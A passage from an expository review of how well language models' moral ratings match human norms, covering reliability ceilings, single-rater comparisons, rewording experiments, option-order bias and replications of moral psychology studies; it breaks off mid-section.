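The following table applies the formula to items on which two people's ratings correlate at .30. The last column is for a hypothetical model whose ratings correlate at .96 with the true averages.

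| Raters per item | Reliability | Ceiling | Model's correlation with the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .30 | .55 | .53 |
| 10 | .81 | .90 | .86 |
| 30 | .93 | .96 | .92 |
| 100 | .98 | .99 | .95 |

The model's answers are the same in every row. Its correlation rises from .53 to .95 only because averaging the human ratings removes what is particular to each rater. The .95 measures how well the model follows what the raters have in common, and the .53 measures how well it would predict any one rater's ratings.

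A correlation based on about 30 ratings per item, as in Clifford's set, is therefore not directly comparable with one based on Mickelberg's 100. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* recommends using two or more human datasets where possible, so that researchers can also see how well one group of people matches another. It also describes a quick check of model estimates for the pleasantness and emotional intensity of English words, in which about 20 people rated 100 words for each quality. The correlations were above .9, but the researchers had deliberately chosen words with widely spread estimates, which makes a high correlation more likely.

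Unreliable norms probably don't explain the weak agreement within each group of Schröder's vignettes. About half of the 374 participants rated each original item. With that many raters and the published standard deviations, noise in the norms would limit the correlation to about .97 for the seven moral items and .91 for the six immoral ones, far above the observed −.09 and .41.

### One person as the standard of comparison

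A researcher who wants to use a model in place of a human participant needs to know how well one participant's ratings match the others'. The usual method is to set one person's ratings aside, average everyone else's, and correlate the two. Repeating this for each person gives a range of human correlations to compare with the model's.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a study of advertisements in chatbot replies, compared GPT-5 with 36 human raters. GPT-5's ratings correlated more strongly with the group average than the ratings of 29 of the 36 people did. One explanation the paper offers is that developers train models to reflect people's aggregate preferences, while an individual's judgments also contain personal quirks.

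Strimling's team made the comparison with distances instead of correlations, and several models besides GPT-4.5 outdid nearly all the volunteers. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 99.5% of them, GPT-5 beat 99.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 98.0%. Each volunteer had rated only 50 of the 555 scenarios, so the team also scored each model on the same 50 as the volunteer it was compared with, and the result held.

Claude Sonnet 4 did this well despite its clumped estimates, and it still beat 96.0% of the volunteers after its estimates were rounded to whole numbers. Beating a single person is evidently not very hard. A volunteer who rates every scenario one point too generously is off by one point on average, even if she orders the scenarios perfectly.

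Error in the human averages limits how closely a model's ratings can match them, much as the reliability ceiling limits the correlation. The median standard error of the human averages in this dataset was 0.32 points, so even a model whose ratings equaled the true averages would differ from the observed ones by about 0.26 points on average. GPT-4.5's mean absolute difference of 0.68 should be compared with 0.26, not zero.

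The published standard deviations show how much people differed on each of the 13 vignettes, which allows a rough version of the single-person comparison. One person's ratings would correlate with the norms at about .88 across all 13 vignettes, .16 within the immoral group and .29 within the moral group. These are low estimates because the standard deviations include differences in how severe people are in general, which don't affect a correlation.

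Over all the items, GPT-4o-mini's correlation of .99 is higher than a typical person's, but so is that of the imaginary rater who answers only 4 or −4. Within the two groups, the model's correlations are .41 and −.09. The first is probably higher than one person's would be and the second probably lower, but there are too few items for either difference to mean much. These low correlations are a reason not to treat the model as a replacement for human norms, but they don't show that it orders these acts worse than an individual would.

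A group of people is a stricter standard than one person. Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, proposed the "number needed to beat", the number of people whose averaged ratings are as good as the model's. For four sets of ratings of English words, GPT-4's number was always above one but sometimes as low as two. Combining human ratings with GPT-4's worked better than using either alone.

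The same correlation can be equivalent to the average of many raters or only a few, depending on how closely people agree. On items where two people's ratings correlate at .30, the hypothetical model's correlation of .96 is what the average of about 27 raters would reach. People agreed far more closely about the sentences that Cho and colleagues used. If the study's Krippendorff's alpha of .82 is close to the typical correlation between two raters, one person would reach about .91, the same as Gemma 2 9B. The average of only about four people would match GPT-3.5's correlation of .97.

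*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* also found that averaging more people's judgments raised the correlation with the group a lot, while averaging several models' judgments raised it only a little. The paper suggests that models' judgments may be less independent than people's, which fits the shared errors Strimling's team found.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns the single-person comparison into a statistical test for deciding whether a model may replace human annotators. The test leaves out each annotator in turn and compares how well the model and that person agree with the remaining annotators. Many models passed on many of the datasets, but results could differ within a single dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model passed for questions about color, but the models did poorly on questions about asymmetry and irregular borders. A model could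 likewise pass on moral vignettes about theft and fail on ones about disloyalty, so a pass on the whole set would not show that it can replace human annotators for every kind of vignette.

### When the order is enough

Defenders of correlation can point out that rating-scale numbers are somewhat arbitrary, as the two different norms for the faked soccer foul show. Requiring a model to match one sample's numbers exactly would hold it to a standard that a second sample of people might also miss.

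For many purposes, researchers need only the order of the vignettes. A model with a correlation of .95 could have produced a good shortlist of immoral and neutral acts for *Did he or didn't he?*, and a small human sample could then have confirmed the choice. The same applies to piloting, where researchers test draft vignettes and discard those that fall on the wrong side of the scale.

A model's exaggeration is also easy to correct with some human data. Fitting a straight line to predict the human ratings of the 13 vignettes from GPT-4o-mini's ratings reduces the typical error (the square root of the average squared difference) from 1.07 points to 0.37. But predicting each vignette's rating as the human average for its group, moral or immoral, reduces the error to 0.34. So on these vignettes, the corrected ratings are no more accurate than predictions based only on whether a vignette is moral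 or immoral.

This matters when an experiment needs two acts that are equally bad. A researcher who relied on GPT-4o-mini would have accepted confining one's wife and breaking a combatant's hand as a match, because the model rated them only 0.04 apart, but people rated confining one's wife 0.70 worse. The researcher would also have rejected executing surrendering troops and closing the elevator door, which the model rated 0.53 apart, although people rated them almost alike, at −2.49 and −2.36.

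The Spearman correlation measures agreement about order more directly than the Pearson correlation does. For the 13 vignettes it is .82, noticeably lower than the Pearson correlation of .99. Someone who correctly sorted the acts into good and bad, then guessed the order within each group, would get an average Spearman correlation of .75.

### What a sound comparison would report

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They concluded that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. A few additional figures would make such a match much easier to interpret, and the table gives them for the 13 vignettes.

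| Measure | What it is for | Value for the 13 vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, all items | Overall fit to a straight line | .99 |
| Pearson correlation within each valence | Telling apart acts on the same side of the scale | .41 (immoral), −.09 (moral) |
| Spearman correlation | Order alone | .82 |
| Mean absolute difference | Typical size of an error | 0.94 points |
| Model's average minus people's | Overall leniency or severity | −0.26 points |
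| Model's standard deviation divided by people's | Stretching | 1.34 |
| Number of distinct scores | Clumping | 13 for the model, 13 for people |
| Ceiling from the reliability of the norms | Best correlation to be expected of any model | Above .99 |
| One person's correlation with the norms | Comparison with a participant | About .88 |
| Correlation for a rater who answers only 4 or −4 | Comparison with knowing only the valence | .99 |

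The correlations within each valence need confidence intervals, since splitting a set of vignettes leaves fewer items in each part. The number of distinct scores is informative only if the researchers also state how many answers they averaged. GPT-4o-mini has 13 different scores here partly because each is an average over ten runs, and its six scores for immoral acts all fall between −4.00 and −3.47.

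Most of these figures require no new data. To calculate them, researchers need little more than each item's average human and model ratings, the standard deviation of the human ratings, and the number of human raters, all of which Schröder's team published for its 30 vignettes.

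## Experiments that change the wording, the context or the answer format

If a model's rating depends on what happens in a vignette, the rating should change when the events change but not when only the layout of the question does. Models have failed both kinds of test, and there are three main explanations.

One explanation is contamination. A model that learned a published vignette or its rating in training may repeat the familiar answer after the vignette has changed. Another is shallow reading, in which the model responds to prominent words and misses how the rest of the sentence alters their meaning. The last is format bias, in which the answer depends on the order or labels of the options. These explanations predict different results when the wording, context or answer format changes.

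| Test | If contamination is the cause | If shallow reading is the cause | If format bias is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vignette in ordinary words | Agreement falls | Agreement stays high | Agreement stays the same |
| Published vignette with few words but much meaning changed | Agreement falls | Agreement falls | Agreement stays the same |
| Same vignette with the options reordered or relabeled | Answers stay the same | Answers stay the same | Answers change |

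Rewording a published vignette therefore can't separate contamination from shallow reading. The best-known experiment of this kind did exactly that.

### Thirty vignettes with a few words changed

Schröder and colleagues took 30 scenarios from Dillion's 2023 study and wrote a second version of each, keeping most of the words but changing the meaning. For example, they changed "to shame him" to "to shave him" in a scenario where Person X cuts off a local elder's beard. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios. They warned participants that some behaviors might seem bizarre and asked them to rate those behaviors anyway.

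GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-3.1 70B and Centaur received the same instructions and some rated examples. Centaur is a version of that Llama model that other researchers had trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments.

| Rater | r with people, original items | r with people, reworded items | r between the rater's own original and reworded ratings | Average shift in points |
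|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | .54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | .97 | .46 | .89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | .99 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | .99 | .64 | .80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .99 | .61 | .83 | 1.25 |

The paper identifies GPT-3.5-Turbo as the model Dillion's team used, but their 2023 article names text-davinci-003. The correlation of .97 therefore extends the earlier finding to a related model rather than replicating it with the same one.

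Human ratings of the original and reworded items correlated at .54, so someone who ignored the rewording and repeated the human norms for the original items would have scored .54 on the reworded ones. GPT-4o-mini did no better than this, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the reworded items correlated at .98 with the human norms for the originals.

In the beard item, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, since shaving somebody is harmless. GPT-4o-mini's average went from −3.90 to −3.82. In another item, Person X works on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners, and the reworded version changes "wrongfully" to "rightfully". People's rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while the model's barely moved, from 3.86 to 3.81.

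GPT-4o-mini's rating shifted most on the item about traps for stray cats. When the cats were changed to rats, its rating rose from −3.96 to −1.59, and people's rose from −2.78 to 1.24. The model still rated the act unethical. Its average rating did not cross zero on any of the 30 items, whereas people's did on eight.

### Similar text or similar meaning

Schröder and colleagues attribute the results to how language models learn. Because models are trained on sequences of tokens, the researchers expect a model to extend what it has learned to similar sequences, whether or not their meanings are similar. For example, "shame" and "shave" differ by one letter, and most of the sentence around them is identical.

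The published item ratings allow a partial test of this. GPT-4o-mini's rating changed by more than one point on four items, which account for about half of its total change. One is the rats item. In the other three, the reworded version has someone take a wounded combatant's hand instead of breaking it, copy a classmate's notes instead of an answer sheet, or remove a pizza from a dead body instead of eating off it. On the hand and notes items, the model's ratings changed more than people's did. Replacing "broke" with "took" alters the text no more than replacing "wrongfully" with "rightfully", so similarity of text can't be the whole explanation.

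However, the size of the model's shifts was almost unrelated to the size of people's (r = .07 across the 30 items). GPT-4o-mini's ratings evidently reflected some changes in meaning, but not particularly the ones that shifted people's ratings most.

Cho's team garbled the sentences, which changed the text but mostly kept the meaning, and the models' moral ratings held steady. This doesn't show that the models responded to the meaning, because a garbled sentence about donating a kidney still contains the words "kidney", "save" and "stranger". A model that responded mainly to such words would pass Cho's test and fail Schröder's, which changed the meaning but mostly kept the text.

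The results on Strimling's everyday scenarios are harder to explain this way, because two scenarios may differ only in whether somebody laughs at a job interview or at the movies. GPT-5's ratings still correlated at .95 with people's ratings. Some of this correlation comes from differences between behaviors, but a model that ignored the situation would rate laughing the same everywhere.

The differences between Schröder's four models are also evidence against a limit that all language models share. Llama's average shift was almost three times GPT-4o-mini's. After the team corrected for multiple tests, the correlation between original and reworded ratings was significantly higher for the two OpenAI models than for people (.54), but not for Llama (.80, p = .28) or Centaur (.83, p = .12).

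Llama and Centaur may still have responded differently from people, because thirty items give such a test little power and another test did find a difference. The team predicted the reworded ratings from the original ones, first with a single line for people and model together, then with a separate line for each. Separate lines fitted significantly better for both Llama (p = .007) and Centaur (p = .003). Centaur was also hardly any closer to people than Llama was, despite its further training on millions of human responses. OpenAI's chat models were more rigid, which raises the question of what post-training does to such judgments.

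### Strange vignettes and older models

Many of the reworded items are bizarre. For example, Person X rescues a tree from an injured kitten, keeps his wife from leaving earth or interacting with aliens, and closes the elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in. People disagreed more about the reworded items, with an average standard deviation of 2.23 points, compared with 1.58 for the originals. An average near zero may combine ratings from people who took the sentence literally, thought it was a joke, or misread it as the ordinary version.

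People too may have read some of the items shallowly. Driving an hour out of one's way to take a friend to work scored 3.14, and driving one second out of one's way scored 3.01, although a one-second detour requires almost no sacrifice.

The averages were still precise despite this disagreement. With about 187 raters per version, chance error would still allow a perfect model to correlate with the reworded norms at about .99. But the disagreement lowers the correlation expected between one person's ratings and the norms. By the same rough method as for the 13 vignettes, that correlation would be about .88 on the 30 originals but only .49 on the reworded items. By this estimate, three of the four models matched the reworded norms better than a typical individual would, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, at .46, did slightly worse.

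Agreement looks worse when measured by distance. GPT-4o-mini's mean absolute difference from the norms rose from 0.89 points on the original items to 2.78 on the reworded ones. If people's ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a typical person's ratings would differ from the reworded norms by about 1.8 points. Averaging ratings from more people would reduce the difference, but averaging more runs of GPT-4o-mini would not have helped, because it made nearly the same error each time.

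Strangeness can't account for the worst errors either. These are the six reworded items on which GPT-4o-mini was furthest from people:

| Reworded behavior | People | GPT-4o-mini | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 | 5.16 |
| Running on the course during a marathon in order to win | 1.22 | −3.90 | 5.12 |
| Closing the elevator door on an elderly mosquito | 1.22 | −3.28 | 4.50 |
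| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 | 4.30 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and trying to locate its key | −0.47 | 3.74 | 4.21 |
| Paying off debts before buying food for one's children | −0.32 | 3.81 | 4.13 |

Only the mosquito is absurd. The other five describe things that people really do, and a careful reader would have no trouble understanding them.

Some of the researchers who reported the original .95 correlation replied to the criticism in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They call many of Schröder's items semantically incoherent and argue that a test of humanlike judgment needs humanlike questions. They had 727 Americans rate 72 of the original scenarios and 72 new rewordings. They also retested Schröder's items and asked people how clear each scenario was. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen-3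 32B and a version of GPT-5 from August 2025.

Models agreed more closely with people on scenarios that people found clear, and they could partly predict which scenarios people would find confusing. This supports the complaint about the items, but clear scenarios are probably also more like the text that models learn from, so Schröder's team would also expect better agreement on them. The new rewordings may also be an easier test than swapping "wrongfully" for "rightfully". They vary the help or harm that an act causes, the vulnerability of the person affected and whether the act is intentional, which are largely the features that Dillion's 2023 article suggested models can detect easily.

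GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and GPT-3.5-Turbo is older. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the rewording experiment with a model released in 2026. The errors in the table are therefore good evidence about the models Schröder's team tested but weak evidence about current ones.

### Contamination as an explanation of high agreement

Contamination would also produce the drop on reworded items. A model that had learned to associate the elder's beard with condemnation might give the new sentence the rating that fits the familiar one, even when the two differ by a letter. Schröder and colleagues leave this possibility open, describing the original scenarios as close to the training data or contained in it.

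Vignettes and their human ratings are available for models to learn from. Wasson and colleagues, for instance, print a table of Clifford's vignettes with the human wrongness rating for each, including the stray cats (3.6 out of 4), the copied exam answers (3.4) and the man who confines his wife (3.3). Their paper dates from November 2026, which is too late to have influenced the models in Schröder's study, but future training data may well include it.

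If GPT-4o-mini were repeating published ratings, its answers should be closer to those ratings than to a new sample's. Converted to Dillion's scale, the three published ratings are −3.6, −3.4 and −3.3. Schröder's volunteers gave −2.78, −2.24 and −3.00, and GPT-4o-mini gave −3.96, −3.80 and −3.98, which is closer to the published ratings in all three cases. On the elevator incident, however, the model's rating was closer to the new sample's average than to the milder published norm. Repeating published ratings therefore explains at most three of the four answers, while a general tendency to give extreme ratings explains them all.

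New vignettes provide stronger evidence. GPT-3.5's ratings correlated at .97 with human ratings on sentences from Cho's team that are newer than the model. A high correlation therefore does not require contamination, but contamination could still help a model order acts that are about equally bad, which this set hardly tests.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, did more to keep their material out of training data. They adapted 12 scenarios from an unpublished database of vignettes and collected responses from ordinary volunteers and professional philosophers. Such a set protects against contamination only until it is published, so each new generation of models needs new vignettes. The most informative set would contain pairs of ordinary sentences that differ by a few words, cover a wide range of severity and are not adapted from published items. Contamination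 would be the better explanation for models' failures on altered versions of famous vignettes if they handled these pairs well, but shallow reading would be the better explanation if they failed on both.

### Adding context to a dilemma

Researchers can also add to a scenario without changing its original wording. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) did this in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, using dilemmas in which preventing some harm requires breaking a moral rule. In one, saving a group of hostages requires killing the leader of the gang that kidnapped them.

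Each dilemma has up to three variations. One spells out the consequences, such as preventing innocent deaths and further crimes. Another describes the victims' suffering, here their screams and pleas on a recording. A third makes the victims close to the decision-maker, so that the hostages become "your family". The pair measured how far a variation $v$ of scenario $x$ moved a model toward the rule-breaking action $a^*$:

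$$\text{shift} = P(a^* \mid v(x)) - P(a^* \mid x)$$

The researchers tested 22 tuned models and asked each question in three formats and both option orders, ten times each. Averaging over the formats and orders largely removes format bias from the comparison. Nearly all models moved toward breaking the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. The added consequences had the largest effect on most models.

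In the human comparison, 132 people, mostly young Europeans, answered 20 of the dilemmas, each seeing only one version of each. Their answers shifted most when the victims were close to them (12.2 points), less when the text described suffering (10.5) and least when it spelled out consequences (8.3). They were told to follow their gut feeling, which may have weakened the effect of consequences.

In the table below, agreement is the share of the 20 plain scenarios on which the model and the people both favored breaking the rule, both favored keeping it, or were both roughly divided. The other columns give the rank correlation between the model's shifts and the people's.

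| Model | Agreement on plain scenarios | Shifts with consequences added | Shifts with suffering added | Shifts with closeness added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | .65 | .40 | .50 | .28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | .60 | .34 | .41 | .32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .50 | .40 | .20 | .09 |
| GPT-5.1 | .45 | .06 | .11 | .03 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 (Mistral 7B) | .35 | .52 | .61 | .18 |
| Llama-3 8B | .30 | −.31 | −.04 | .25 |

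Sauter and Schirmer conclude that a model can match people on the plain scenario without responding to context the way people do. OpenHermes agreed with people on only seven of the 20 plain scenarios, but when the text added consequences or suffering, its shifts followed theirs more closely than Claude Sonnet 4.5's did.

Still, models that matched people better on the plain scenarios tended to shift their ratings in ways more like people's, with many exceptions. Across all 22 models, agreement on the plain scenarios correlates at .61 with the average of the three shift correlations.

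The human shifts are also too uncertain to support firm conclusions about any one model. Each shift is the difference between two percentages, each based on about 33 people, and chance would typically move such a difference by around 11 or 12 points. The published effect sizes imply that people's shifts varied across scenarios with a standard deviation of 11 to 16 points, so much of that variation may be noise. Even if a model's shifts had matched the true human shifts exactly, they might have correlated only modestly with the measured ones.

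The results for individual scenarios are more informative. In a scenario about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform, adding consequences changed people's answers moderately, but some models went from never choosing the ban to always choosing it. In another scenario, a military order told the decision-maker to stand down while civilians were in danger. Every variation of it changed people's answers a lot and models' answers hardly at all. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that training models to follow instructions made them treat the order as binding.

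These additions are all morally relevant, but *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tests additions that should make no difference. Adding irrelevant text to scenarios with a clearly right answer made models less likely to choose that answer. Negative texts lowered the probability by 5 to 15%, neutral ones by 2 to 8% and positive ones by 4 to 8%. Since neutral and positive texts also lowered it, the mood of the text can't be the only cause, and the extra text itself seems to interfere.

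### Option order and labels

Format bias matters most when a model must choose between options. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Awad and colleagues published in 2018, people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto (2024) turned the task into text in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*. He generated 50,000 scenarios and asked GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Llama 2 7B to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2" for each. He gave GPT-4 only 10,000 of them because of the cost.

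He calculated how much each attribute, such as age or species, changed the probability that the model would spare a group, averaged over the other attributes. Most of the models preferred to save humans over pets and more people over fewer, as people do. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to the human pattern overall, although GPT-4's preferences were often stronger than people's. PaLM 2 slightly favored saving the smaller group. When asked why, it often answered, falsely, that fewer people would die, which suggests that it had not compared the groups.

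Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced Takemoto's results for Llama 2 almost exactly, then changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". With the new labels, the model chose (B) in nearly every valid answer, and almost all of its apparent preferences reversed.

A model that always picks (B) should show no preferences at all, so they checked the scenarios and found that Takemoto's program had not balanced them. Where the scenarios contrasted a larger group with a smaller one, about three quarters attached the larger group to Case 1. Suppose that a share $q$ of scenarios does this, and that a model picks Case 1 with probability $c$ whatever the scenario says. It will then appear to prefer the larger group by

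$$\Delta P = (2q - 1)(2c - 1)$$

If the larger group is listed first in 75% of scenarios ($q = .75$), a model that always picks the first option seems to favor the larger group by .50, and one that always picks the second seems to favor the smaller group by the same amount. This false preference disappears when each group is listed first equally often ($q = .5$).

The imbalance explains the reversal under the new labels well, but Llama 2's original results less well. In those results, the model chose Case 1 in only 53% of its valid answers, for which the formula gives .03. The bias could have been stronger in some types of scenario than in others.

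After balancing the scenarios, Oh and Demberg compared each model's answers across 16 versions of the same question. Some versions changed the labels or the order, and others made small changes such as turning the instruction into a question.

| Model | Answers changed by "(A)" and "(B)" labels | Answers changed by swapping the cases' contents | Same answer in all 16 formulations |
|---|---|---|---|
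| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 52% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 78% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 43% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 19% | 12.6% |

Random guessing would change about half of the answers each time. Mistral changed 78%, which is worse than guessing, because it often chose the same label after the answers' contents had been swapped. The largest model's 12.6% is far above chance, because guessing would produce the same answer 16 times in a row in only about one case in 33,000.

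The largest model was most consistent on questions where people have strong preferences. Its answers were inconsistent in 16% of cases on average for pairs that differed only in species, and in 70% for pairs that differed only in gender. Random guessing would give 75%, because each case compares the answers to three prompts. The model therefore had a fairly stable preference for saving humans over pets, and almost no stable preference between men and women.

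Oh and Demberg also asked the models to choose between killing pedestrians and sparing them, where the answer is obvious. Llama 3.1 70B was right 99% of the time when the options had "Case" labels and 94% when they had letters, so it could do the task. But it answered only 65% of these questions correctly in all 16 formulations. Printing option (B) before option (A) caused much of the inconsistency, perhaps because that layout was rare in the model's training data.

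Format bias also appears in much newer models than these. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 dilemmas, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning. Every configuration showed at least one format effect: an effect of option order, an effect of option labels, or a bias toward "yes" or "no". On the yes-or-no questions, Google's models favored the option printed first, while all the Claude models with a sizable order effect favored the one printed last.

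Huang also had the models rate both courses of action in each dilemma, varying the length of the scale, its direction and the wording. These ratings were much steadier than the forced choices. On an index from −1 to 1, ratings from equivalent questions typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21, whereas format effects in the forced choices reached about 0.9. When the models stated their decision in free text and a second model classified it, the results agreed well with the ratings (a median correlation of .87 across configurations).

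Forced choices such as Takemoto's are therefore much more vulnerable to format bias than the ratings behind the correlation of .95. Format bias also explains Schröder's results poorly, because the original and reworded items used the same rating scale. The remaining explanations are shallow reading and contamination.

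## Moral psychology experiments repeated with models as participants

Schröder's team changed vignettes to find out what the models' ratings depend on. Moral psychologists have long done the same with people. They write two versions of a story that differ in one respect, give each version to a different group and compare the groups' average answers. Two classic findings are that people judge harm more severely when it is a means to a goal than when it is a foreseen side effect, and that they judge harmful acts more severely than equally harmful omissions.

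Several teams have repeated moral psychology experiments with language models as participants, mostly in 2023 and 2024. Companies have since replaced those models several times, so the older results are mainly of historical interest.

### How a model can match the averages and miss the effect

Suppose people rate four harms from −4 to 4, each in two versions. In one version the harm is a side effect of doing good, and in the other it is the means of doing good. The ratings below are invented.

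| Harm | People: side effect | People: means | Model A: both versions | Model B: side effect | Model B: means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short delay | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| A lost job | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| A broken leg | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| A death | −3.0 | −3.5 | −3.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Model A's ratings correlate with people's at .99, although they are the same whether a harm is a means or a side effect. Model B's ratings show the same half-point difference between means and side effects as people's do for every harm, but they correlate with people's at only .11 because the model rates a death like a short delay.

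The correlation barely registers the effect because the harms differ so much more from one another than the two versions of each harm do. If $V$ is the variance of the human ratings between stories and $e$ is the size of the effect, a model that gets the stories right and misses the effect will have a correlation of

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{V}{V + e^2/4}}$$

Here $V$ is 5 and $e$ is 0.5, so the effect accounts for just over 1% of the variance in human ratings. A model that reversed the effect, judging harm used as a means more leniently, would still have a correlation of .98 with those ratings.

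### Means, side effects and avoidable harm

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses stories from 24 cognitive science papers. Twenty of the papers, with 144 stories, are about causation, and four, with 62 stories, are about morality. In one of the moral stories, a demolition expert can save a crowd only by dropping a cinderblock on the head of a teenager who is about to set off an explosion by accident. Twenty-five people answered yes or no to each story, and 72% said that dropping the cinderblock was permissible.

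The team sorted the stories into three categories, depending on whether more than 60% of people said yes, fewer than 40% did, or the share was in between. They sorted the models' answers the same way. On the moral stories, GPT-4's category matched people's 42% of the time, the best result of any model. But 29 of the 62 stories fell in the middle category, so a program that always chose that category would have scored 47%. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, whose ratings of short vignettes had correlated at .95 with people's in Dillion's study, scored 20%.

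This is a harsh measure, because 25 answers don't show very reliably which category a story belongs in. If people in general are evenly split on a story, a sample of 25 will fall outside the middle category by chance about 23% of the time. The team also used a measure that leaves out the ambiguous stories. It is the probability that a model gives a higher chance of "yes" to a story that most people call permissible than to one that most people call impermissible. Guessing would score .5. GPT-4 scored .74 and text-davinci-003 scored .61, but the team warns against comparing the two models directly because it obtained their probabilities in different ways. A model that had ordered short vignettes almost perfectly was therefore only somewhat better than guessing on dilemmas where most people agreed.

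To find out why, Nie and colleagues had two experts label each story with the factors that the original researchers had varied. The weight that people or models give to a factor is then a difference between two averages. For avoidability, for example, it is

$$\Delta = \bar P(\text{yes} \mid \text{harm inevitable}) - \bar P(\text{yes} \mid \text{harm avoidable})$$

where $\bar P$ is the average share of people, or of the model's probability, behind "yes".

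| Factor | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means or a side effect | More permissible as a side effect | No clear preference in any model |
| Inevitable or avoidable harm | More permissible if inevitable | Much heavier weight in ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1 than in the other models |
| Personal force, such as pushing someone | Less permissible | The same only in ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
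| Whether the agent also saves himself | More permissible if he does | The reverse in text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4, but not in Claude 1 |
| Abnormal or normal event (causal stories) | Abnormal events 25 points more likely to count as the cause | Stronger in text-davinci-003, absent in the smallest models |
| Broken rule or broken regularity (causal stories) | Broken rules count more | The same in GPT-4 and Claude 1, the reverse in text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT |

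Misreading explains some of the smaller models' errors. In ten causal stories that OpenAI's text-curie-001 got wrong, its explanations misstated the facts of eight. GPT-4's explanations of ten stories it got wrong misstated no facts, so its disagreement with people evidently had another cause.

These weights are rougher than the formula implies because the factors were not randomly assigned to the 62 stories. Stories with inevitable harm may also differ from the rest in the number of lives at stake or in how familiar they are. A cleaner estimate would require versions of the same story with every combination of factors.

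*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) presents such a set, produced by having GPT-4 fill in templates. Each of the 50 scenarios has eight versions, which cover every combination of three factors: whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it is avoidable or inevitable, and whether it results from an action or an omission. In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which will temporarily deprive residents of it. In the inevitable version, a city mandate would close the park anyway. In the omission version, a colleague renovates the park and Noor doesn't prevent it.

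The team tested ten of the scenarios on 100 people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. They used only mild harms because severe ones had masked the other effects in earlier work. People rated harm as less permissible when it was a means to an end (estimated difference −0.09, 95% interval −0.16 to −0.03) and when it was avoidable (−0.24, −0.31 to −0.18). GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 showed both effects too.

The third factor was whether the person acted or failed to act. The team had predicted that people would judge actions more harshly than omissions, and the paper reports no credible effect. But its published estimate for permissibility is 0.08 in the opposite direction, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.15 that excludes zero. Fränken and colleagues suggest that people may not see failing to stop a colleague as an omission in the usual sense of letting events take their course. The models showed no clear difference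 between actions and omissions either, and a model that reproduced the textbook omission effect on these items would have disagreed with the human participants.

GPT-4's success with means and side effects seems to contradict *MoCa*, where no model distinguished the two. The wording of the items may explain the difference, because the means versions contain the phrase "as a means to", whereas readers of the older stories have to infer the causal structure. GPT-4 also had trouble with that structure when writing the items. It failed to keep means and side effects apart when it produced both at once, so the team had to request them separately. And since GPT-4 wrote the scenarios it was tested on, they may suit it better than scenarios written by a psychologist would.

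The best-known comparison of this kind uses the trolley problem. In the lever version, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man in front of the trolley. People accept pulling the lever far more readily than pushing the man. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the results of 1,000 requests for advice on each dilemma. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and pushing the man 0% of the time. o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, advised pulling the lever 99.2% of the time and pushing the man 40.1% of the time.

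Both models reproduce the direction of the human effect, but their levels differ so much that neither could be used to estimate how many people would pull the lever. *A moral Turing test* likewise reports that two GPT-3.5 models reproduced the difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas, in a comparison with 30 people. Success on these dilemmas is weak evidence because philosophers and psychologists have published discussions of them for decades, usually including how people respond. Pushing a man also involves personal force, which pulling a lever doesn't, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of harming someone as a means rather than as a side effect.

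### The "correct answer" effect

Some models give nearly the same answer each time they are shown the same version of a story, whereas people's answers vary. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) found this when they repeated 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large project in which laboratories around the world reran well-known psychology experiments. They ran text-davinci-003 about 1,000 times per study and treated each run as a simulated participant.

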